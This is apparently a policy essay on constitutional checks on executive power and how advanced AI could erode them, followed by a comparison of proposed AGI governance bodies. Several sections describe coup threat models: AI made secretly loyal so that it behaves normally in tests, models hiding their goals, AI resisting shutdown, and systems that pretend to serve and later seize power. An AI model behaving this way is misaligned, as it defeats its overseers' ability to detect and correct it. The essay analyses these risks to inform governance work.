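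An expiry rule is harder to avoid if it applies to the power itself, whatever the government calls the situation. In April 2025, Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would end a president's new tariffs after 60 days unless Congress approved them. The Cato Institute's *A Decade of Bipartisan Attempts at Tariff Reform* counts at least 70 bills and resolutions to curb the president's tariff powers since 2017. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress after the November elections to begin limiting emergency powers more generally. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

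## What advanced AI changes in these arguments

The designs described so far all assume that people staff the government. They assume that a ruler needs soldiers and clerks to carry out orders and cannot watch them all, and that legislators and judges can understand what the ruler does and have some time to react. Nobody had much reason to state these assumptions while there was no alternative to human staff. Advanced AI could make each of them false, though probably not all at once.

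### Rulers who no longer need people

Louis-Napoléon could overthrow the French republic in 1851 because soldiers and police obeyed him, whereas Pedro Castillo's attempt to seize power in Peru in 2022 failed because the armed forces refused to support it. Even a ruler who has taken the capital needs people to keep the country running. In March 1920 rebel troops drove the German government out of Berlin, but workers went on a general strike, many civil servants refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed after four days.

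Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without such supporters. The most direct way is to replace human staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect this by default, because many people will want military and government AI to follow the law. But they think a leader could get loyal systems anyway. In one of their scenarios, a country hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots as tension with a rival grows. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. A head of state who commands the armed forces also has a respectable reason to demand obedience, which makes the demand harder to refuse.

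The head of an AI company could instead make its systems secretly loyal to him, so that they behaved normally in tests but served him when an opportunity came. At present this would take a lot of technical work, and somebody would probably notice. But if AI systems took over the company's research, he could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation, and each generation into the one after, until an army bought systems that contained it. Developers have already demonstrated models that hide their goals until they can act on them, although Forethought describes the deception AI was capable of in early 2025 as basic and easy to discover.

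A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves. Rising costs could leave only one or two leading AI projects, and a project whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead of the others. That project's executives might restrict employees' access on security grounds while keeping their own. They could then use AI to hack an army's automated weapons, or to design and build a private force before anyone noticed.

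The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and cyber attack. Loyal systems become dangerous mainly after governments and armies have given AI important jobs, though a secretly built private force would not require that. The risk is higher with a single leading project, but it exists with several. It also exists if developers fail to make AI pursue the goals they choose, because a would-be dictator might then stage a coup with systems that only pretended to serve him and later took power themselves.

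Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the argument is a forecast. Its central step does not require a fully automated army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. But partial automation would leave many people who could still refuse to cooperate. A group that held the capital with robots would need people to run the ports, power stations and data centres, just as the German rebels of 1920 needed workers to run essential services. The danger is greatest once AI can do most of that work too.

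Replacing human staff with AI would affect all three designs. A confidence vote removes a prime minister because officials and soldiers then start to obey the successor, and impeachments and elections work the same way. A vote against a leader may change nothing if the AI systems obey that particular person, though systems that obey whoever lawfully holds the office might hand over power more reliably than people do. De Lolme thought a single executive was safe only where soldiers would refuse to follow him against the constitution. With an automated army, somebody has to decide whether it will refuse such orders before the systems go into service.

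### A chief who can watch every official

A US president may now dismiss most agency heads, but he still cannot supervise nearly three million civilian employees. Rozenshtein recalls Harry Truman predicting that "nothing will happen" when Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gives orders as president. Rozenshtein thinks AI could make this supervision possible. Agencies could check their memos and decisions against a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social-media posts, and the president could correct a sample of its answers from time to time. Agencies could then follow the model's estimate of his views even on matters he has never considered, such as wetland permits and organic food labels.

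Rozenshtein describes four other mechanisms, which would widen what a president can do. The first is emergency powers. Past emergencies mostly ended when the war or economic crisis did, but constant AI-assisted attacks could justify permanent ones, and the surveillance set up for one attack would remain for the next. The second is enforcement. Agencies ignore many minor offences because they lack staff, but an automated system could find every foreigner who overstays a visa and start proceedings. Congress set harsh penalties assuming that officials would pursue only serious cases, so full enforcement would make the law more severe than Congress intended.

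The third mechanism is persuasion. The constitutional guarantee of free speech does not limit what the government itself says, so a president could use AI to send every citizen a different message at almost no cost. The fourth is national security secrecy. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this a "double black box". The people who run an AI system may be unable to explain its decisions, and classification hides those decisions from Congress and the courts.

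In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a published conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn a president's wishes when those wishes are unstable. He also pointed out that presidents learn from their officials' deliberations, and he was very sceptical that the government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein replied that AI would only have to represent the president better than a long chain of human subordinates does, and that a presidency even 10% more powerful would matter a great deal. That claim is much easier to defend than the claim that AI would give a president complete control. It also implies that AI would be more like the telegraph, which let Abraham Lincoln send orders to distant generals who could still ignore them.

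DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, thinks the greater change would come from information moving up to the president. He imagines a model in the Oval Office that draws on data from the whole government and advises the president directly. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island, and a model might have given John F. Kennedy a better estimate. Most limits on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency rules, which need not bind a president, but constitutional limits on searches and a law on preserving presidential records would still apply. DiNapoli also warns that a model that flattered the president could create an echo chamber.

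A model of this kind would strengthen Hamilton's case in one respect, since a better-informed president should make better decisions. But officials have often been able to restrain presidents partly because they knew things the president did not. The model could reduce that advantage, and a president could also use it to identify officials who were working against him.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) considers what the government would lose if AI replaced many of these officials. Employees sometimes refuse unlawful orders or tell outsiders what is happening. Americans learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because people inside the government or the armed forces spoke up. Developers would build government AI to keep secrets, so officials might prefer to use it for their most controversial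 work. If a government system hacked a politician's email, the politician might be unable to prove who did it. Katyal's proposal for checks inside the executive depends on people with consciences and careers of their own, so it would have little effect on a department that no longer employed them.

### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could try to make AI agents refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious official would. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this for AI agents in government in *Law-Following AI*, and add that the agents should not use illegal means to carry out legal orders. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their boss and obey the law only when breaking it might get the boss into trouble.

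One argument for controlling AI agents through design rather than punishment is that they do not fear prison or lawsuits. In one example, a warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, and the prisoner permanently loses some of his sight. The prisoner could sue a human warden and would probably receive damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it, because the law does not treat it as a person. He also could not sue the medical staff it had deceived, and in some states he could not sue the state either.

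A reliable law-following system could be safer than human staff, since officials throughout history have carried out plainly criminal orders. But someone must decide what the law requires. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss letting a system predict how a court would rule. That prediction can differ from existing precedent. When Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, *Humphrey's Executor* still protected them. A system that followed that precedent would have refused to lock them out of their offices, while one that correctly predicted the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026 would have obeyed the order.

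The workshop also discussed whether a system should interpret a statute by its wording or by its purpose, and how strictly it should obey. People often resent perfect enforcement of laws, even ones they support, such as traffic laws. Human officials answer these questions differently, so some of their mistakes cancel out, whereas a developer's answer would apply to every copy of a system.

If the president's own lawyers decide which orders the AI system should treat as lawful, the system may restrain everyone in the executive except the president. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter therefore ask whether to reform the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive on what is lawful. If the AI company decides, a private business gains a veto over government action. Referring every doubtful order to a judge would avoid both problems, but it would be slow and would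 remove much of the benefit of using AI.

The proposal is strongest for clear cases, such as an order to arrest legislators on their way to a vote. A system could refuse such orders itself and pass doubtful cases to a named official, whom a court could later hold responsible. But the system will not always be able to identify a clear case. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write legal justifications that persuade the system to cooperate, and that a system may lack the information to judge an order.

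Obedience to law also offers little protection once a would-be dictator controls the lawmakers. An AI system that followed the latest statute would have served Hitler after the Enabling Act and Viktor Orbán after he replaced Hungary's constitution. Somebody would have to teach it to recognise when a law no longer came from a free legislature, and courts and scholars often disagree about that.

### Stopping a system and using it

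Montesquieu thought it enough for a legislature to examine the executive's conduct afterwards. This works if someone can still repair the damage. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI system probing the American electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. Within three minutes, an American system has disrupted the attacker's military networks. An officer learns of it a minute later, the president hears at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from the news later that day.

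Hamilton's argument from speed does not favor a single executive here, because one president would be as late as a committee of three. The important decision came earlier, when someone authorized the system to counterattack without human approval. That decision was not urgent, so a legislature could have debated it for months. As machines take over the decisions that must be made fastest, people have more reason to spend time on the rules they set in advance.

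A judge can order the government to stop an unlawful action, but O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter point out that AI systems may finish acting before a court can intervene. Anyone they harmed could then only seek a remedy, which is hard to get from the federal government and may not repair the damage.

Somebody closer to the system must therefore be able to stop it. The company or agency that runs it is the obvious candidate, because its staff will usually be the first to see that something is wrong. But Madison would not have relied on them alone, since those who judge whether a system is safe may also gain from running it. Outsiders cannot demand a stop if they do not know what the system can do, and Forethought noted in 2025 that AI companies did not have to tell the public what models used only internally could do. Forethought suggests that contracts between AI companies and governments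 let each side veto especially dangerous projects.

The need for speed is a good reason to let one person stop a system, but not to let that person use it alone. An unnecessary stop usually wastes time and money, while a wrongful use could be impossible to reverse. If any one of several bodies may stop a system, its continued use needs the consent of them all, which is the strictest rule in the earlier approval example. For large groups of autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve an order, with more approvals for a bigger change of aims, and possibly letting a court veto unlawful orders.

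Stopping an AI system can also do harm. Shutting down a system that is defending a power grid could let an attack succeed, and a foreign government might bribe or deceive whoever holds the switch. Shutdown also cannot recover stolen data or secrets. The switch has to work even if the AI system resists shutdown, so Forethought wants autonomous weapons to have a remote switch under human control that does not depend on the AI's own judgement.

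### Whether overseers can still judge

A legislature can supervise a central bank even though legislators know less about money than the bankers do. They can question the governor with help from their own economists. Even if the bank explains itself badly, they can see whether prices are stable and choose a new governor when the term ends.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such checks would weaken together if the authority belonged to an AI system far more capable than its overseers. The overseers could not follow its explanations. They could not tell whether its results were good, because it would understand the measures of success better than they did and could influence those measures. They also could not be sure that it would submit to a penalty. Each check becomes unreliable when the overseers cannot judge the system for themselves.

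Rost tests this on an imagined AI system that has authority over a limited subject and honestly tries to do its job. People can override it and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost still finds serious failures on four of six requirements. Better institutions might fix two of them: the temptation to keep giving a successful system more authority, and everyone's dependence on a single system. The other two would need new political theory, because it is unclear how anyone could justify a decision that no citizen can understand, or how citizens could effectively contest a ruler far more capable than they are.

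The conclusion is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once the overseers can no longer judge well enough for the checks to work. The paper gives no evidence of when AI will reach that point. Rost also acknowledges that some reasoning which now looks incomprehensible may only be hard to inspect, in which case better tools could solve the problem.

Rost's example is also an AI that holds power itself, whereas a governing body for a decisive AI capability would consist of people. Many of the facts its overseers most need would concern those people. An auditor can find out who gave an order, who had access and whether a required vote took place without understanding how the AI designed a weapon. People can also check some results they could never have produced. For instance, a simple computer program can verify a long mathematical proof written in a suitable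 form.

Rost's warning is more convincing when overseers get their information from the system they oversee. If a legislature, a court and an auditor all ask the same AI model what happened, one false answer could mislead all three. Their three approvals would then be worth little more than one, as in the earlier example where the three bodies always judged alike. A secret loyalty in the model would make this worse. Forethought points out that if one AI project were far ahead of all others, outsiders might lack the skill to find a secret loyalty in its systems, and the project's own AI auditors might share it.

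Several AI systems could check one another, as Rost suggests. DiNapoli would likewise divide a president's model into separate agents, so that one agent's invented facts would not reach the others. However, agents built from the same model may share its faults. Systems trained differently by different developers would check one another better than copies of one model would, though they could still make the same mistakes if they had learned from similar data.

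### Stronger checks, and the cost of delay

AI could also strengthen the institutions that restrain an executive. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors could report breaches only after they had happened, but an AI auditor could read every order as officials issued it. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government systems could be designed to report abuses to Congress, answer its subpoenas and carry out court orders automatically. AI could help legislators negotiate and draft a bill quickly enough to respond before a president's action became too hard to reverse. Judges often defer to executive agencies because the agencies have more expertise, and they would have less reason to defer if the courts had equally good AI tools.

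The executive may also need its own AI to protect the public. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that several safety proposals use trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones, because people alone will eventually be unable to keep up. A government that banned AI from its offices to prevent tyranny might be unable to supervise the companies that build AI.

These tools would help most where legislators or judges lack time and knowledge. They would do much less to counter party loyalty. The senators who acquitted Trump in 2021 had been in the Capitol during the attack and did not need AI to inform them about it. Moe and Howell's problem would also remain, since each legislator would still gain little from defending Congress as a whole. But AI could let a few determined members do defensive work that now takes a large staff. The effect also depends on whether Congress and the courts can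 get these tools as early as the president does. The executive has more money, more staff and more tasks for AI, and one person can decide to adopt it.

The strongest argument for a powerful executive may come from a foreign rival. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's group warns that other governments might adopt AI agents without hesitation and that the United States might feel compelled to follow. Forethought adds that once AI speeds up its own development, a delay of a few months could mean an enormous difference in capability. If a project is six months ahead of a rival and each major review halts its progress for two weeks while the rival continues, thirteen reviews would use up the lead. With a lead of only one month, two reviews would use up nearly all of it. A governing body in that position would have to save slow approval for the few decisions it could not reverse.

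The same argument is useful to anyone who wants to escape oversight. Rozenshtein expects supporters of presidential power to say that the country cannot afford congressional delays in a race with China, and he fears that the race could become a permanent emergency. The executive would also control much of the secret information about how close the rival was. Legislators could judge the claim better if their own analysts had access to that information.

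## Proposed governing bodies for a decisive AI capability, compared with the three designs

A governing body in charge of a decisive AI capability would have to decide when to start a training run, when to release a model, what goals to train into it and when to stop it. Somebody would also have to choose and dismiss the project's leader and audit the project, including the leader. Some of these decisions are much easier to undo than others. A project can restart a training run that it stopped by mistake, but it cannot get back a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) once outsiders have them.

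No organization is known to hold a decisive AI capability yet, but several writers have designed bodies to govern one. OpenAI and Anthropic, which might build such a capability, already have unusual arrangements for restraining their leaders. Comparing these bodies and arrangements with the three constitutional designs means asking who makes each decision, who can block it and who can remove the person who made it.

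### An international project with an American majority

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a coalition of democracies that would develop AGI together. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization a group of governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. He expects many of his specific numbers to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would need the project's approval for very large training runs of their own. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do its work.

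Forethought's companion note on world government argues for several governments rather than one because, if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The note also proposes fixing each country's voting power in advance, because AI might let a country increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and so outvote the others under a system of one person, one vote.

In MacAskill's proposed project, each shareholder's votes would be proportional to its equity. The US would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that obey the project's rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions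 include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the goals that company may train into a model, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

The US could block any major decision, because everyone else together holds only 48% of the votes. Any four founders could also block one, however few votes they held, because only five founders would be left to agree.

The US could not pass a major decision alone. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point more than they would need. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares of about 1.9% each and one of them voted no, the others would need votes from outside the founding group.

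However, this margin is misleading because companies can buy equity but cannot vote, so every share they buy gives the remaining votes more weight. If companies hold *c* of the 100 points of equity, the US share of the votes is 52 ÷ (100 − *c*).

| Points of equity held by companies | US share of the votes | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| 10 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
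| 15 | 61.2% | 4.7 |
| 22 or more | 66.7% or more | 0 |

The US could also hold two thirds of the votes by itself before the project has sold any shares. MacAskill wants to sell the last 23 points in stages. If unsold shares carry no vote, the US would begin with 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and would have that share when the project chose its first contractor and its first model's goals. If the countries that merely obey the rules received profits but no votes, companies would need to hold only 12 points for the US to reach two thirds.

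In these cases only the rule about six founders would restrain the US. That rule is in MacAskill's proposal but missing from the draft treaty in his appendix, which requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments. Under the draft, the US might therefore be able to rewrite the treaty alone. Adding the founders' rule to the treaty and requiring two thirds of all equity, including nonvoting shares, would fix this.

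Even with these changes, nobody could take control of ordinary decisions away from the US. Appointing the project's director is not listed as a major decision, so the US could presumably keep a director whom the other eight founders distrusted. The design is closest to Hamilton's presidency, with the US as the single executive and the other founders in a role like the Senate's in consenting to treaties.

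MacAskill defends the American majority as realistic, since the likely alternative is that the US or its companies build AGI alone. He thinks other countries could offer money, talent and a secure supply of chips, and could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment if the US refused to join. He argues that these threats would not need to be very credible, because the US would give up so little. Such a small concession makes the plan easier to negotiate, but it also means the plan does little to prevent American domination.

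He treats the arrangement as temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. The original Intelsat gives some reason to hope that the US would give up its majority. An American company, Comsat, held 61% of the votes under the interim agreements of 1964, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. But by then other countries were using the satellites heavily and could have built their own. After an intelligence explosion, the US might not need its partners. The draft treaty has no rule for a missed deadline, so the US could keep its majority by refusing to agree to anything else.

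### Whether kill switches and divided weights would hold

MacAskill worries that the US might seize the data centres once they have produced AGI. He would put half of the computing power in the US and half in other founding countries, and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and split them among the nine founding countries, so that decrypting them would require six of the nine.

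Cryptographers have known how to divide a secret in this way since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a method based on curves. In practice the project would divide the key that decrypts the weights, because the weights themselves are far larger. The key is the height of a secret curve at zero, and each founder receives one other point on the curve. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, six points are enough to reconstruct it and find the key. Five points leave every possible key equally likely, so a spy who stole five founders' parts would learn nothing about the key, and the US alone could not decrypt a stored copy.

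But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so while it is running in an American data centre, its weights are in the memory of machines that American soldiers could seize. Chips that keep their memory encrypted would make copying harder, though an owner with time and good engineers might still succeed. Dividing the key therefore protects stored copies much better than running ones.

If a foreign government has to send a signal to shut the system down, the US can disable the kill switch by cutting the cable. Chips that stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue would be safer, because cutting the cable would stop them too. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, discusses chips that need a special licence to operate, and cites a RAND Corporation estimate that such technology could take several years to develop and deploy. She also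 wants data centres cut off from outside networks to prevent theft, which would rule out remote shutdown. The other founders would then need their own people in the building, and the US could expel them.

Giving nine governments a switch also creates a risk of unnecessary shutdowns. MacAskill does not say whether one government could act alone. If one could, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly stopping a particular run, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Requiring two founders to act together would reduce it to about 7%, and if the US did seize a data centre, at least two of the other eight should readily agree to a shutdown.

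These devices would make it hard for the US to break the agreement secretly or by accident, and might delay a breach long enough for the others to respond. They would probably not stop a government willing to use force that already had enough chips. The other founders' control of chip-making equipment is a stronger threat while the US still needs new chips, but it weakens as American AI learns to design and build replacements. Much would depend on whether the US still needed officials and engineers who could refuse to help.

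### One American project with a safety board

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would happen if the US government put AGI development into a single project under its own control, but takes no position on whether it should. She notes that the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, might let the executive control so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute how far the executive could go without Congress or the courts.

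Under one proposal, an act of Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or reject the project's riskiest steps. One model for this board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It has up to five members, no more than three from the same party. Unlike the proposed board, it can only make recommendations.

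The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board each time it wanted to train a model, move to the later stages of training, let its own staff use the model, or give the model access to new systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a complete case for the safety of systems much more advanced than today's. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause, and should accept the delay.

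Stopping a run would be much easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt training through one designated official. That official would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The board would ultimately decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt. A saboteur could misuse this system, but would lose control of the pause after about an hour.

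The project would also have auditors to check whether staff followed the safety rules, and a team to estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage. Hastings-Woodhouse separates this team from the risk managers, because the managers might adjust an estimate to suit a decision they already wanted.

The design applies Madison's checks to whether a system is safe, but not to what the government does with it. Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately keeps the board out of strategic decisions, partly to avoid giving it too much power. A president could therefore obtain a technically safe system and use it against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse asks the project to prepare for an internal coup, which might call for an emergency shutdown or military intervention. These measures could work against a rogue director, but they would be much less useful against a president, who commands the armed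 forces.

The paper also explains how to appoint board members but not how to protect them from dismissal. It appeared in September 2025, before *Trump v. Slaughter*, and a president could probably now remove the members of such a board at will. He could then defeat the supermajority rule by dismissing those who voted no, unless Congress also required a minimum number of members in office.

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups advises governments not to centralize AI development in a single project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks. With several leading projects, the developers' systems can check one another, and the army does not depend on a single supplier. If a government centralizes anyway, the report recommends a partnership with companies rather than nationalization, oversight by legislators, courts and preferably allied countries, and several organizations selling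 access to the resulting models.

MacAskill wants a monopoly because it would let the project slow down. If several projects are racing, each has a reason to skip safety work, and a thief has more places to steal from. The choice between the two positions depends on whether a race or a coup is the greater danger, and nobody can measure either well. But the case for a monopoly also depends on its internal checks. If the president could dismiss the single project's board, the monopoly would remove outside competitors without adding anything that could restrain him.

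### OpenAI's board and the chief executive who came back

In its note on world government, Forethought doubts that a company should hold such power. Company boards were not designed to restrain political rulers, and once AGI existed, a chief executive might outwit the board, make a deal with it or ignore it. A board's ability to remove a powerful leader has already been tested at OpenAI.

In 2023 a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and the company's investors had no vote. On 17 November four of the six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board's power to dismiss him was roughly the power a parliament has over a prime minister.

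Over the next three days the board named two interim chief executives. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him.

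Boris Johnson lost office in 2022 because his ministers resigned. Altman returned to OpenAI because employees threatened to resign. In both cases, the formal vote mattered less than the people who did the work. The employees had several reasons for supporting Altman, including that the crisis put an expected sale of their shares at risk. The directors also gave them little explanation and no successor they wanted to work for. A rule like Germany's would have required the board to agree on a successor before it could dismiss Altman, which might have prevented a failed dismissal or shown the board that the dismissal would fail.

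A future board might not face a revolt like this if AI systems did most of the company's work, but its vote might have no effect if the chief executive controlled access to those systems.

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as profit. According to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the company and Microsoft holds 27%, but only the Foundation appoints the board. The Foundation can also remove directors. After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI kept a safety committee under the Foundation, and the committee can halt the release of a model.

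The Foundation therefore still has a power of removal similar to a parliament's, but the directors who would use it are not very independent of the company. When the reorganization took effect, nearly all of them also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves. The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values its stake at the end of 2025. The directors do not keep this money, but a decision that badly hurt OpenAI's business would also reduce what the Foundation could give to charity.

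OpenAI has paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at least once, in September 2026, to improve safety and security, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Two months later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading developers agree on capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. They argued that a company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals continue. This is also a reason not to rely on OpenAI's own leaders to order the next pause.

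### Anthropic's trust, and who may rewrite Claude's rules

Anthropic has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to restrain its leaders. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they meet Madison's test of independent pay better than OpenAI's Foundation does. The trust elects a majority of the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

In early October 2026, the trust did not have that majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed seven board seats, four of which the trust elected. One of those four was empty, so each side had three directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

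Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned public share sale, described a new structure. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust could elect and remove a majority of the directors but could not dismiss the chief executive directly. The seven founders would have 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the founders would decide together how to cast those votes, and that each founder who stayed would have one vote in that decision. Four founders could therefore outvote all the public shareholders on these matters.

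The trust's majority may depend on one director. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust alone elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. If this account is right, the founders could keep rejecting candidates who seemed likely to vote against them, though they could not choose the seventh director themselves.

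The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust is not public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. This might protect against trustees who abused their position. But the trust is supposed to restrain the founders, and they could escape it by winning over the employees. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how strongly a workforce may support its chief executive.

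The founders' special share would eventually disappear, after most of them had left. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Companies adopt staggered terms to make hostile takeovers harder. Such terms would also make it harder to replace a bad board quickly, and quick replacement is the main advantage of parliamentary government.

Anthropic also has a document it calls a constitution, which sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave. Under it, Claude is to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately. The political economist Andrew Hall argues in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that this is not a real constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can change it at any time. He compares the company with Frederick the Great, the tolerant Prussian king whose good intentions did not bind his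 successors.

Hall is right that the document cannot restrain Anthropic if the company decides to retrain Claude. It could still be useful against a single employee or executive who wanted Claude's help with a coup but lacked the authority to retrain it. The danger would come from a small group that controlled both the text and the training. The trust could in principle replace the directors who let this happen, but only after finding out about it.

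As a first step, Hall suggests an external board of five to seven people with a guaranteed right to see safety tests and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment for 90 days, either by its own vote or after a petition from employees, while independent experts reviewed it. Anthropic would grant this power by contract and could not dismiss the members. The company could also promise to accept such oversight on the condition that its main rivals did the same, as countries do in arms control.

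A 90-day delay would give outsiders time to react without letting them run the company. But it would be a serious disadvantage in a close race, and the contract would have to define deployment carefully. A model that Anthropic used only to train its next model might never count as deployed, although Forethought's report on coups describes this kind of internal use as especially dangerous.

### What the US government can do under the accord

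President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary promises. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, create an internal team to check the controls, and hire an external auditor. Trump called the approach "self-policing".

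The companies agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also set a target of 31 January 2027 for an independent committee of each company's board to meet and review whether the company is complying.

An auditor could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or hidden. But the company would hire and pay the auditor, and the government cannot use the accord to stop a training run or punish a company that breaks its promises. Each company's existing leaders still make the decisions about training and release.

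Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the defence secretary. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it has 120 days to send Trump and his chief of staff a report on AI risks, security and regulation. Its charter also proposes studying whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches and hacking incidents. Until Congress creates such a duty, the Force can do little more than ask companies to report. It told them to report incidents after its first meeting in mid-October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

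The Force has unity, because one person leads it and answers to one president. It began work within two weeks, much faster than Congress could have passed a law. But it lacks the legal powers to do the job, which Hamilton also considered an ingredient of energy. It also cannot check the president, because Trump can dismiss every federal official on it except the vice president. That includes one of its three vice chairs, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, whose predecessors had some protection from dismissal before *Slaughter*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress had not authorized the plan. A law could give the Force real powers over companies, but without independent members and reports to Congress it would mainly increase the president's control over AI.

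### The bodies side by side

Most of these bodies focus more on stopping a dangerous AI system than on removing a dangerous leader. OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to parliamentary removal, but the vote would fall to a handful of people rather than an elected legislature. The two public projects have stronger checks on building and releasing AI, but both leave one government with a great deal of control over what happens afterward.

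| Body | Who decides | Who can block | Who can remove the decider | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single executive | One person | No colleague | Voters at the next election, or a legislature by impeachment | – |
| Rival branches | Several bodies that must agree | Each body | Different voters or appointers for each body | – |
| Parliamentary government | Prime minister and cabinet | A majority of the legislature | The same majority, at any time and for any reason | – |
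| Intelsat for AGI | The US on ordinary matters; two thirds of votes and six founders on major ones | The US or any four founders, on major matters only | Nobody can end the US majority without its consent | Single executive, with rival branches for major decisions |
| Centralized US project | The safety board on development; the president on use | The board, the president or, briefly, any technician | Probably the president, for board members; voters or Congress, for the president | Rival branches for safety, single executive for use |
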